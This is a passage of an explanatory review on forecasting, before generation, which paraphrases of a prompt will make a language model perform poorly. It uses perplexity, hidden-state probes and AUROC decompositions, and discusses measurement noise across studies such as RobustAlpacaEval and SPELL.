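# Predicting Bad Prompts Before Running Them

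## What it means to predict a bad prompt before running it

A prompt is the whole text that a language model receives before it starts to answer. People can word the same request in many ways, and the quality of the answer often depends on the wording. Before the model generates anything, researchers try to predict which wordings will lead to poor answers. "Bad" refers only to the quality of the answer, not to whether the prompt is dangerous.

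*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. OPT 175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, was used to sort articles from the AG News collection by topic. Each prompt contained an article, followed by an instruction (the part of a prompt that states the task and stays the same from one article to the next) and a list of possible topics. Four of the instructions gave very different results. With "What is this piece of news regarding?" the model chose the right topic for 40.9% of the articles. Accuracy was 52.4% with "What is this article about?", 68.2% with an instruction that asked for "the best way to describe this article", and 71.2% with one that asked for "the most accurate label".

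The four prompts are not perfect paraphrases, since asking for a label is narrower than asking what an article covers. Still, few people would have expected the choice among them to make a difference of thirty points, or could have ranked them correctly. Gonen and colleagues proposed that much of the difference depends on how predictable an instruction's language is to the model, which they measured by the instruction's perplexity (defined below).

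Evaluators would use a forecast of which prompts will do badly to find out how low a model's score can fall when users phrase things unluckily. Without one, they have to run every wording and grade every answer, so a test with eleven wordings per request takes eleven times as much running and grading as a test with one. Automatic methods for improving prompts generally try out candidates on examples with known answers and keep the best one. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't help someone who has one request and no answer key. Such a person could use a warning that their wording is likely to do badly, provided that the warning takes less computation than asking several times.

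A forecast must be based on a pre-execution signal, which is anything measurable before the model generates its answer. The forecaster may pass the prompt through the model to read probabilities or internal values, but may not generate even one trial answer.

### Three targets

"Predicting performance" can mean any of the following:

- predicting which questions the model will get wrong;
- predicting which of two wordings of the same request will do worse;
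- predicting the worst prompt, that is, the wording in a given set of equivalent ones on which a given model scores lowest.

Studies often mix these up, and the commonest confusion is between hard questions and bad wordings. A formula from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a benchmark that alters the prompts of existing tests without changing their meaning, keeps the two apart. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a certain wording and 0 if it does not. The variance of Y over all questions and wordings then splits into two parts:

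Var(Y) = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance between wordings of one question

Suppose a test has two questions with two wordings each. If the model gets one question right under both wordings and the other wrong under both, the total variance is 0.25, all of it between questions. A predictor that only recognises hard questions will look perfect on this test, even though it cannot judge wordings. If the model instead gets each question right under one wording and wrong under the other, the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is between wordings, and the same predictor is useless. Real tests fall between these two cases. Romanou and colleagues found that meaning-preserving changes to the prompt, including rewordings, typos and stray characters, accounted for up to half of a model's variance. They treat that as an upper bound because they ran each prompt once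 and could not separate the effect of the prompt from run-to-run chance.

Finding the worst prompt is also harder than comparing two wordings. A random guess is right half the time with two wordings, but only about 9% of the time with eleven. To name the worst, a predictor must correctly rank one wording below all ten others, and a modest edge on single comparisons may not be enough. A user who only wants to avoid very bad results can steer clear of the bottom few prompts without identifying the exact worst one.

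### The signals and the scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they assign a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how unexpected a text is under those probabilities. For a text of N tokens t₁ … t_N it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Take a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, the average is −1.040, and exp(1.040) is about 2.83. One can read this as the model facing, on average, a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty, and low values indicate familiar language.

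Because perplexity is an average, a single bizarre word in a long prompt may hardly change it. Min-K% Prob is the average log-probability of only the least expected k per cent of the tokens. In the example, it is −1.386 when k is 50. Researchers introduced it to detect whether a text was part of a model's training data.

Both measures use only a model's output probabilities. A hidden state is an internal vector, often of several thousand numbers, that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. Studies usually use the hidden state of a prompt's last token, since by then the model has processed the whole prompt. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether the coming answer will be correct.

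Several measures show how well a signal predicts a prompt's performance. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the rank orders. If prompts with lower perplexity scored better, the correlation between perplexity and score would be clearly negative. Cao and colleagues treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak or absent. Pairwise accuracy is how often a predictor picks the better of two wordings, with chance at 50%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with chance at 0.5.

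### RobustAlpacaEval

Most early work on sensitivity to wording varied the instruction for a whole task, as in the news example, and reported averages over many inputs. Cao and colleagues argued that real requests rarely divide into an instruction and an input, and built a benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, in which each request stands alone. It uses 100 varied requests from TinyAlpacaEval, a condensed version of a widely used test of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them so that they kept the meaning and read naturally. Each request therefore has eleven wordings, including the original. Turning one paraphrase into another takes about 72 word changes per hundred words on average.

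GPT-4 Turbo scores the model's answer by comparing it with its own and estimating the probability that the model's is better, so a win rate of 50 means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest, highest and average scores over the eleven wordings, then averaged each of these over the requests.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
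| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 16.32 | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) | 17.46 | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 24.56 | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.61 | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.48 | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 29.57 | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.23 | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 |

The worst column shows the score a model would get if every user happened to choose the least favourable of the eleven wordings for their own request, so it doesn't correspond to any one style of writing. Llama-2-70b-chat would score 9.38 with the least favourable wordings and 54.86 with the most favourable, which is slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. From the 7b to the 70b version of Llama 2, the average score rises by almost ten points, but the gap between worst and best also grows, from 38 points to 45.

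One request behind these averages asks whether an email is spam, given its subject line, "Dermatologists don't like her!" Under the original wording, Llama-2-7b-chat called the email likely spam and scored 0.9922 out of 1. When a paraphrase told it to "examine the email topic" and decide whether to categorise it as spam, the model reached the opposite verdict, gave four reasons to trust the email, and scored 0.0005.

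The worst score in the table depends on how many wordings one tries. For Llama-2-70b-chat, the lower of two wordings averages 21.01, the lowest of five 13.95 and the lowest of ten 9.93. Cao and colleagues judged ten paraphrases to be enough because the curve flattens, though at eleven wordings it is still falling by half a point. Comparing worst scores between studies that tried different numbers of wordings will therefore be misleading. The worst score also depends on chance. If scores vary at all from run to run, the lowest of eleven will be below the average even when all eleven wordings are equally good. Cao and colleagues give no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of the 45-point gap is due to the wording. The spam example suggests that a good part is, but it is one case, chosen to illustrate the point.

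Cao and colleagues then tested whether perplexity, Min-K% Prob, hidden states or the models' own choices could identify the worst prompts, but none did so reliably.

### Do newer models still behave this way?

All seven models in the table date from 2023 or early 2024, and current systems are far stronger. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) reran RobustAlpacaEval on somewhat later but still small models they had fine-tuned themselves. Llama-3-8b scored 1.44 at worst, 47.24 at best and 15.39 on average, and Mistral-7b-v0.3 scored 0.01, 43.62 and 12.62. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of Cao and colleagues, but the spread is just as wide.

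*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on 2025 models. It tested thirteen models on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, and the team kept a rewording only if it differed enough from the original and passed two automatic checks of meaning. They switched off random sampling, which removes one source of the noise described above. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the share of questions a model gets right under every wording is the equivalent of the worst score. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 and for Qwen3-32B, with and without its reasoning mode, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

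| Model and test | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 94.2 | 88.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 71.1 |

GPT-4.1 was measured as failing nearly a third of school mathematics problems under at least one fair wording, but this probably overstates its failures because some rewordings may be faulty. People who checked a sample of the GSM8K rewordings agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time. Each question has more than eight rewordings, so a small share of faulty ones can make a model appear to fail many questions. Average accuracy over the wordings also drops by a similar amount, 3.3 to 6.4 points,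 for all thirteen models, strong and weak, which is roughly what a fixed share of faulty rewordings would produce. Faghih and colleagues added a second judge to address this, which raised the agreement to about 97.7%, and a substantial gap between the best and worst wordings remained.

Scores on whole benchmarks seem to vary much less with wording. Romanou and colleagues compared scores on the original questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks with scores on the least favourable of several kinds of paraphrase. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points on average, and GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. Most of the 29 models plotted in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also lost accuracy on paraphrased questions, but their ranking changed little. However, a benchmark total can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. Faghih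 and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and by majority vote over all wordings, yet the outcome (correct, incorrect or no attempt) differed on 23% of the questions.

Some frontier models score nearly the same on some tasks whatever the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law-school admission test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points across 1,037 questions whether they received no special prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format. When a model gets nearly every answer right, there are few prompt failures to predict. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), by contrast, the prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue, and it scored 53.9% when the prompt included worked examples and 92.9% when it did not. The two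 prompts differ in content as well as phrasing, so this is not strictly a case of bad wording, but the prompt with examples lowered the score by 39 points on a task the model could do.

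## How a predictor's score should be read

Researchers usually summarize a failure predictor's performance with a single pooled AUROC. This is the share of success–failure pairs, drawn from all the questions in a test, that the predictor ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. Nearly all of these pairs compare attempts at two different questions, so the pooled score mostly measures how well the predictor tells easy questions from hard ones. Someone choosing between wordings of a question needs to know how well it ranks pairs from the same question.

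Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, separately wrote the pooled score as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts answer the same question. The within-question AUROC is the predictor's score on those pairs, and the between-question AUROC is its score on the rest.

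A predictor that scores only the question, for example by estimating its difficulty, gives every attempt at that question the same score. Every same-question pair is then a tie, and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, however good the estimate. If a test has only one attempt per question, it has no same-question pairs, so λ is zero and the pooled score cannot show whether the predictor would separate a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

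### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 questions with ten wordings each. The model answers 40 questions correctly under every wording, 40 wrongly under every wording, and the other 20 correctly under five of the ten wordings. The 500 successes and 500 failures form 250,000 success-failure pairs. Only the 20 mixed questions supply same-question pairs, 5 × 5 = 25 each, so λ is 500/250,000, or 0.2%.

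Suppose a predictor ignores the wording and gives every attempt a score of 1 if the question is always answered correctly, 0.5 if the results are mixed, and 0 if it is always answered incorrectly.

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-right question | Any other question | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Mixed question | Always-wrong question | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Mixed question | Another mixed question | 9,500 | 4,750 |
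| Mixed question | The same question | 500 | 250 |
| All | All | 250,000 | 245,000 |

The pooled score of 245,000/250,000 = 0.98 makes the predictor look nearly perfect, but its within-question score is 250/500 = 0.5, so it can't help anyone choose a wording.

A predictor that ordered the wordings of each question perfectly but ordered wordings from different questions no better than chance would look useless, because its pooled score would be 0.002 × 1 + 0.998 × 0.5 = 0.501.

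Larger tests make the problem worse. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, λ falls to 0.02%. λ also has little to do with how much the wording matters. By the variance formula of Romanou and colleagues, differences between wordings account for 20% of the variance in the original example, a hundred times their share of the pairs.

The within-question score often rests on little data. In the example, 80 of the 100 questions drop out because they have no success–failure pair. Researchers also have to decide whether to weight the remaining questions equally or by their number of pairs, and this choice can noticeably change the score.

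### Evidence from repeated answers

Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty, each computed from a model's next-token probabilities and averaged over a whole answer. One, the logit gap, is the difference between the log-probabilities of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. Five open models each answered every question many times, using questions from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, 99.05% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer came from different questions. The table shows how often the logit gap put a pair in the right order, averaged over the three tests.

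| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

The pooled score is within 0.003 of the different-question score in every row. For Gemma 4-26B, the pooled score is 0.763, but performance is at about chance when comparing answers to the same question. Scores were also higher for different-question pairs than for same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, test and certainty measure, though the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 47.

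Part of this advantage comes from easy comparisons between questions that a model always gets right and questions that it always gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked this by keeping only the questions with both right and wrong answers, and testing whether questions with higher average certainty also had higher accuracy. The logit gap's score on that test fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its within-question score, with questions weighted equally, was 0.615, and the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 was too small to distinguish from zero. Certainty may therefore not be much worse at comparing answers to the same question than at comparing questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

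Bulut tested how high a predictor can score without reading the answer. The test used a public collection of 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, with two answers for most problems. Bulut scored each answer by the share of the problem's other answers that were correct. This gave a pooled AUROC of 0.873, inside the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that published hidden-state probes reach. Within a question that has both right and wrong answers, however, the method always ranks the wrong ones higher. If a problem has one of each, the right answer scores 0 because the other is wrong, and the wrong answer scores 1 because the other is right, so the within-question AUROC is zero.

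Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads a model's hidden states after it has generated four tokens. The data were 256 answers to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, generated by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Pooled across problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 on a subset of eight answers per problem, close to the published 0.84. Within problems, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. The within-problem AUROC stayed at chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens.

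The hidden states held some information that differed between answers to the same problem. Bulut trained a second probe after removing each problem's average from its hidden states, and it reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Separate probes for single problems did well on three of the 22, scoring between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so those probes had probably detected that the model was about to answer without reasoning. Bulut had not planned this follow-up analysis in advance, and it covered very few problems.

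Both studies compared repeated answers to an identical prompt. Any pre-execution signal is then the same for every attempt, so its within-question score is 0.5 by construction. With rewordings, the signal can differ between attempts, and its within-question score can rise above 0.5 if it reflects something about the wording. The formula applies either way because it depends only on which attempts belong to which question, so a pooled score over rewordings mixes question difficulty with wording quality just as badly. The gap between 0.583 and 0.801 doesn't carry over, because it describes certainty measured during the answer, and perplexity or hidden states could do better or worse on rewordings.

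The tests on RobustAlpacaEval avoid this problem. Cao and colleagues computed each correlation over the eleven wordings of one request and compared only pairs of wordings from the same request, so their results are within-question scores. The problem with these results is the scores that the predictors had to match.

### Noise in the label "worst"

Random variation in the answers or grading is enough to put the lowest of eleven scores below their average. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest would on average be about 1.59 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest equally far above it.

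For Llama-2-70b-chat, Cao and colleagues report an average score of 29.18 and an average standard deviation of 15.61 across the eleven wordings of a request. Eleven draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would, on average, have a lowest score of about 4.4 and a highest of about 53.9. The measured lowest and highest are 9.38 and 54.86. The fit is rough, partly because scores can't fall below zero, but it shows that the 45-point gap gives little information beyond the standard deviation. The gap would be about this size whether the variation came from the wording, the model's random choice of tokens or the grader.

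The way the gap grows doesn't settle the matter either. It averages 16.33 points over two wordings and 45.48 over eleven, a ratio of 2.79, which is close to the 2.81 expected from independent normal draws. Cao and colleagues stopped at ten paraphrases because the growth flattened, but it would also flatten in pure noise.

Generating each answer more than once would show how much of the spread is chance. Cao and colleagues don't report the models' temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token) or mention generating any answer twice. They left out error bars because they considered them less pertinent to a benchmark of worst-case performance. Each score appears to come from a single GPT-4 Turbo verdict.

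Noise also complicates Cao and colleagues' finding that bad wordings are specific to each model. They ranked the wordings of each request by score for every model and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.443 among the three Llama models and 0.238 among all seven models. But unrelated rankings by k models have an average W of 1/k, which is 0.333 for three models and 0.143 for seven. The measured values therefore imply an average rank correlation between two models of only about 0.16 and 0.11. Agreement this low could mean that the models have different weak spots, or that they share weak spots but their scores are noisy. Since agreement is a little above chance, the spread in scores between wordings is probably not all noise.

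The worked example above has the same ambiguity. The model answers each of the 20 mixed questions correctly under five wordings and incorrectly under the other five. Five wordings may always work and five always fail, in which case a perfect predictor would score 1 within questions. Or every wording may work half the time, in which case no predictor can do better than 0.5 on average. If five wordings work 80% of the time and five work 20% of the time, a predictor that scores each wording by its exact rate gets about 0.82. We can't distinguish these cases by running each wording only once.

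### The ceiling that noise sets

Statisticians describe the quality of a label by its reliability, R. For the wordings of one request, R is the variance of their true scores divided by the variance of their measured scores, where a wording's true score is its average over very many answers and gradings. If the noise is independent of the predictor, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √R

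The noise increases the spread of the measured scores but not their covariance with the predictor, so the correlation shrinks. Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, no predictor can be expected to correlate above √R with the measured scores. If scores are also normally distributed, the highest expected pairwise accuracy is ½ + arcsin(√R)/π.

| Reliability of the scores | Highest correlation | Highest pairwise accuracy |
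|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 60% |

With a reliability of 0.10, a perfect predictor would get four pairs in ten wrong, and its correlation would barely pass 0.3, the level below which Cao and colleagues call a relation weak or absent. One can therefore conclude little about a signal from a weak result on a single request. Averaging over many requests gives better evidence, because noise shrinks a correlation towards zero without changing its sign. With eleven wordings per request, the correlation of a signal with no predictive value has a standard deviation of about 0.32 across requests, but its average over 100 requests has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. That average would still show a real relation that noise had reduced to 0.15.

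Estimates of reliability are scarce, and none of the available ones covers equivalent wordings of everyday requests. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) comes closest. It breaks down the variance in ideas that models generated. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for 36.43% of the variance and repeated sampling from the same model for 10.56%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4.22% and 33.70%. Without the variance due to the choice of model, the reliability of a single answer's score is about 0.78 for originality and 0.11 for the number of ideas. The highest correlation a predictor could reach with that score is therefore about 0.88 for originality and 0.33 for the number of ideas. The prompts could steer the models' output, so they were probably not equivalent in meaning. Equivalent wordings would presumably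 differ less, which would lower the reliability.

Low scores may also be the least reliable. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that the best-performing prompts also had low output variance. If this holds for rewordings, the label "worst" is less reliable than the label "best", and so harder to predict.

Evaluators can raise the highest correlation a predictor can reach by generating and grading several answers per wording. With m answers, the reliability rises from R to mR/(1 + (m − 1)R), so four answers raise a reliability of 0.25 to 0.57 and the highest correlation from 0.50 to 0.76. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that when evaluators compare two models on the same questions, chance variation in single answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, and averaging repeated answers reduces it. Comparing two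 wordings has the same structure, which is a reason to think repeated answers are worthwhile there too.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design that needs fewer runs. It measures sampling noise by running one prompt with ten random seeds, and the effect of wording by running 30 wordings at temperature 0. Comparing the two standard deviations for each model and question shows whether wording matters more than chance overall. But because each wording runs only once, the comparison doesn't show whether any particular wording is reliably bad.

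### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how evaluators extract answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, always taking the most likely next token. They scored the multiple-choice tests both by log-likelihood, which takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and with an LLM judge, which compares the model's written answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. On the MATH benchmark, where the conventional scoring program recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, the program and the judge gave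 similarly small spreads.

Newer models show the same dependence on scoring. On a cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the evaluators ranked the options by the probability it assigned them, and 45.7% when it had to write its answer. Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9% with the same change. Another test compared prompts with no examples, with four examples and with a request to reason step by step, using a scoring program that read only the last line of each answer. Scores differed between prompts by up to 40 points for a single model, with a median of 7 points across ten models. Some of that difference may come from whether the right answer ended up on the last line.

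Such artefacts can raise a predictor's score as well as lower it. If some prompts lead a model to write correct answers in a form the grading program can't read, a predictor can score well by recognising those prompts, but its forecasts will fail once someone fixes the program. RobustAlpacaEval uses a judge for every answer, so this fault shouldn't affect it, though the judge adds its own noise.

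Some of the sensitivity remains even with better scoring. Hua and colleagues had people grade 600 answers per benchmark, from 50 questions under each of twelve templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond. A predictor of bad wordings has to predict the changes on the remaining questions. The templates varied the instructions and answer format around a fixed question, so the figures may not apply to rewordings of the question itself.

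Other results show that prompt effects aren't always sampling noise. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from a fixed table of experimental results. Their choices differed between prompts even where each prompt gave highly stable output over repeated runs. Two of the prompts differed only in whether they emphasised statistical significance or effect size. That changes the meaning as well as the wording, so the result doesn't show that equivalent wordings produce stable differences.

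The benchmark of Romanou and colleagues also covers more than rewording. Typos and other damage to words lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, run at temperature 0, by up to 6.49 points on average, compared with 0.38 for paraphrases. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell 21.61 points when stray characters surrounded the prompt, but did not fall on average when a model paraphrased it. So their finding that changes to the prompt account for up to half of a model's variance doesn't show how much careful rewording contributes.

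## Perplexity and instructions for a whole task

Gonen and colleagues argue that an instruction works better when it is built from phrases that appeared often in the model's training text. They first tried to count how often each instruction appeared there. Only 9 of their 108 instructions for sorting AG News articles appeared word for word in OPT's training data, which was too few to analyse, and the developers of many other models don't publish their training data. Perplexity avoids both problems because it reflects near matches as well as exact ones and can be computed without the training data. They hypothesise that, among instructions a person would accept as a reasonable description of the task, lower perplexity goes with better performance on average.

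### The correlations

For each task, Gonen and colleagues wrote or collected between 4 and 13 instructions. GPT-3 paraphrased them, and a translation model then put the results into other languages and back into English. This gave 94 to 178 instructions per task. The tasks were translating single words, naming antonyms, and seven kinds of classification. The models tested were Bloom, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and three sizes of OPT. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions.

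They measured the perplexity of the instruction together with the input, leaving out the correct answer, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs. They included the input because otherwise an instruction would have the same perplexity for every task, and the hypothesis would imply that one very familiar sentence is the best instruction for everything. They measured performance as accuracy and as a label score, which is the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The table shows Pearson correlations between perplexity and these two measures for the two largest models. Negative correlations support the hypothesis.

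| Task | OPT 175B, label score | OPT 175B, accuracy | Bloom, label score | Bloom, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | −0.41 | – | −0.37 | – |
| GLUE CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.59 |
| AG News (news topics) | −0.63 | −0.77 | −0.62 | −0.44 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.47 | −0.35 |
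| Emotion (feelings in tweets) | −0.14 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| Tweet Offensive | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.20 |

Most of the correlations are negative, and the relation is clear for both models on AG News and DBpedia. On IMDB, OPT assigned the correct answer more probability when the instruction was less familiar. On Tweet Offensive, the sign changes with the measure of performance, in opposite directions for the two models. Averaged over the seven classification tasks, the correlation with accuracy is about −0.21 for OPT and −0.34 for Bloom. If perplexity and accuracy were normally distributed, choosing the instruction with lower perplexity would give the better of two instructions about 78% of the time at a correlation of −0.77, and about 57% of the time at −0.21.

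Word translation gave the most consistent results. On OPT 175B, the correlation between perplexity and the label score was between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine target languages. But the instructions for French and Finnish differ only in the name of the language, and any two languages shared an average of 8.6 of their ten lowest-perplexity instructions. The nine correlations are therefore closer to one result measured nine times than to nine independent results.

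Part of that result comes from punctuation. Some translation instructions put the words in quotation marks, as in *The word for "dog" in French is "*, and others don't. Those with quotation marks had lower perplexity and better scores, so a plot of the instructions shows two clusters. Within the cluster that has quotation marks, the correlations on OPT 175B fall to between −0.28 and −0.38, though they remain statistically significant for almost all languages. In the other cluster they are weaker still. An open quotation mark may help because it indicates that a single word comes next. If so, some of the apparent effect of familiarity is due to format, and adding quotation marks would produce it without measuring perplexity.

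Machine paraphrasing could also have produced the correlations artificially by adding garbled instructions that have high perplexity and work badly. Gonen and colleagues looked at the 10% of instructions with the highest perplexity and found mostly ordinary sentences. The highest-perplexity instruction for the grammar task was "Is this example correct English usage?" They also asked outside language researchers to mark unreasonable instructions for AG News and word translation, and removed those. The Pearson correlation for AG News barely changed, from −0.63 to −0.62, while the Spearman correlation weakened from −0.68 to −0.54. The translation correlations changed by 0.03 at most. Garbled instructions are not the main explanation, at least for the two tasks where the correlation was already strong.

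### SPELL

Gonen and colleagues turned the correlation into a method for choosing instructions, which they call SPELL (Selecting Prompts by Estimating LM Likelihood). It has four steps:

1. Write a small set of instructions for the task.
2. Expand the set by paraphrasing and back-translation.
3. Put each instruction together with a sample of inputs, for example 1,000, and rank the instructions by average perplexity.
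4. Keep the few with the lowest perplexity, for example three.

The method needs no correct answers, but it still passes every instruction through the model about a thousand times. For classification tasks, it therefore mainly saves labeling work rather than computation.

The table gives the average accuracy of the handwritten instructions, of the three that SPELL chose, and of the whole expanded set.

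| Task | OPT, whole set | OPT, handwritten | OPT, SPELL | Bloom, whole set | Bloom, handwritten | Bloom, SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE CoLA | 47.7 | 48.5 | 51.7 | 55.5 | 60.9 | 64.5 |
| Newspop | 66.4 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| AG News | 57.5 | 61.9 | 68.4 | 50.3 | 63.5 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | 86.2 | 88.9 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 88.8 | 91.3 |
| DBpedia | 46.7 | 51.7 | 46.0 | 27.2 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
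| Emotion | 16.4 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 35.8 |
| Tweet Offensive | 51.3 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

SPELL beat the handwritten instructions by 1.8 points on average with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. With OPT, it scored higher on four tasks and lower on three. Most of the average gain came from Newspop, where it scored 10.2 points higher, and the average gain on the other six tasks was about a third of a point. With Bloom, it scored higher on six tasks but 12.5 points lower on AG News.

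The loss on AG News came despite a respectable correlation of −0.44 between perplexity and accuracy. The three instructions with the lowest perplexity scored 51.0%, about the same as the whole set. A correlation across a hundred instructions doesn't guarantee that the three with the lowest perplexity will be more accurate than average.

SPELL looks better when compared with the whole set of instructions, as its choices beat the average by about 5.0 points with OPT and 5.8 with Bloom. The handwritten instructions also beat that average by more than three points, so step 2 lowered the average quality and step 3 more than made up for it. Perplexity seems useful for sorting machine-made paraphrases, but only slightly useful to someone who already has a few sensible instructions.

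Gonen and colleagues also report that accuracy varies less among the chosen low-perplexity instructions than among the handwritten ones. With OPT, the standard deviation of accuracy was 5.07 among the three chosen instructions and 6.86 among the handwritten ones. With Bloom, it was 2.6 and 7.47. When they kept as many low-perplexity instructions as there were handwritten ones, the standard deviation for the low-perplexity group rose to 6.32 with OPT and 3.78 with Bloom, which leaves little difference for OPT.

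Perplexity is supposed to reflect what a particular model is familiar with. On the classification tasks, OPT 175B and Bloom shared an average of 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity instructions but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.8, so the models agree somewhat on which instructions work. But perplexity ranks instructions similarly for both, so it can't explain most of the differences between their best instructions. Chance may explain part of the low agreement on accuracy, since an accuracy measured on 1,000 inputs has a standard error of up to 1.6 points and many of the top instructions must be close in accuracy.

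### A test with hand-built instructions

In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) repeated the perplexity measurement on 550 handwritten instructions, varying one property at a time: mood (question, order or statement), tense, active or passive voice, modal verb, and choice of synonym. They ran each instruction on 500 inputs from six datasets, using LLaMA 30B, two sizes of OPT, and the same two sizes of OPT-IML, a version of OPT trained to follow instructions.

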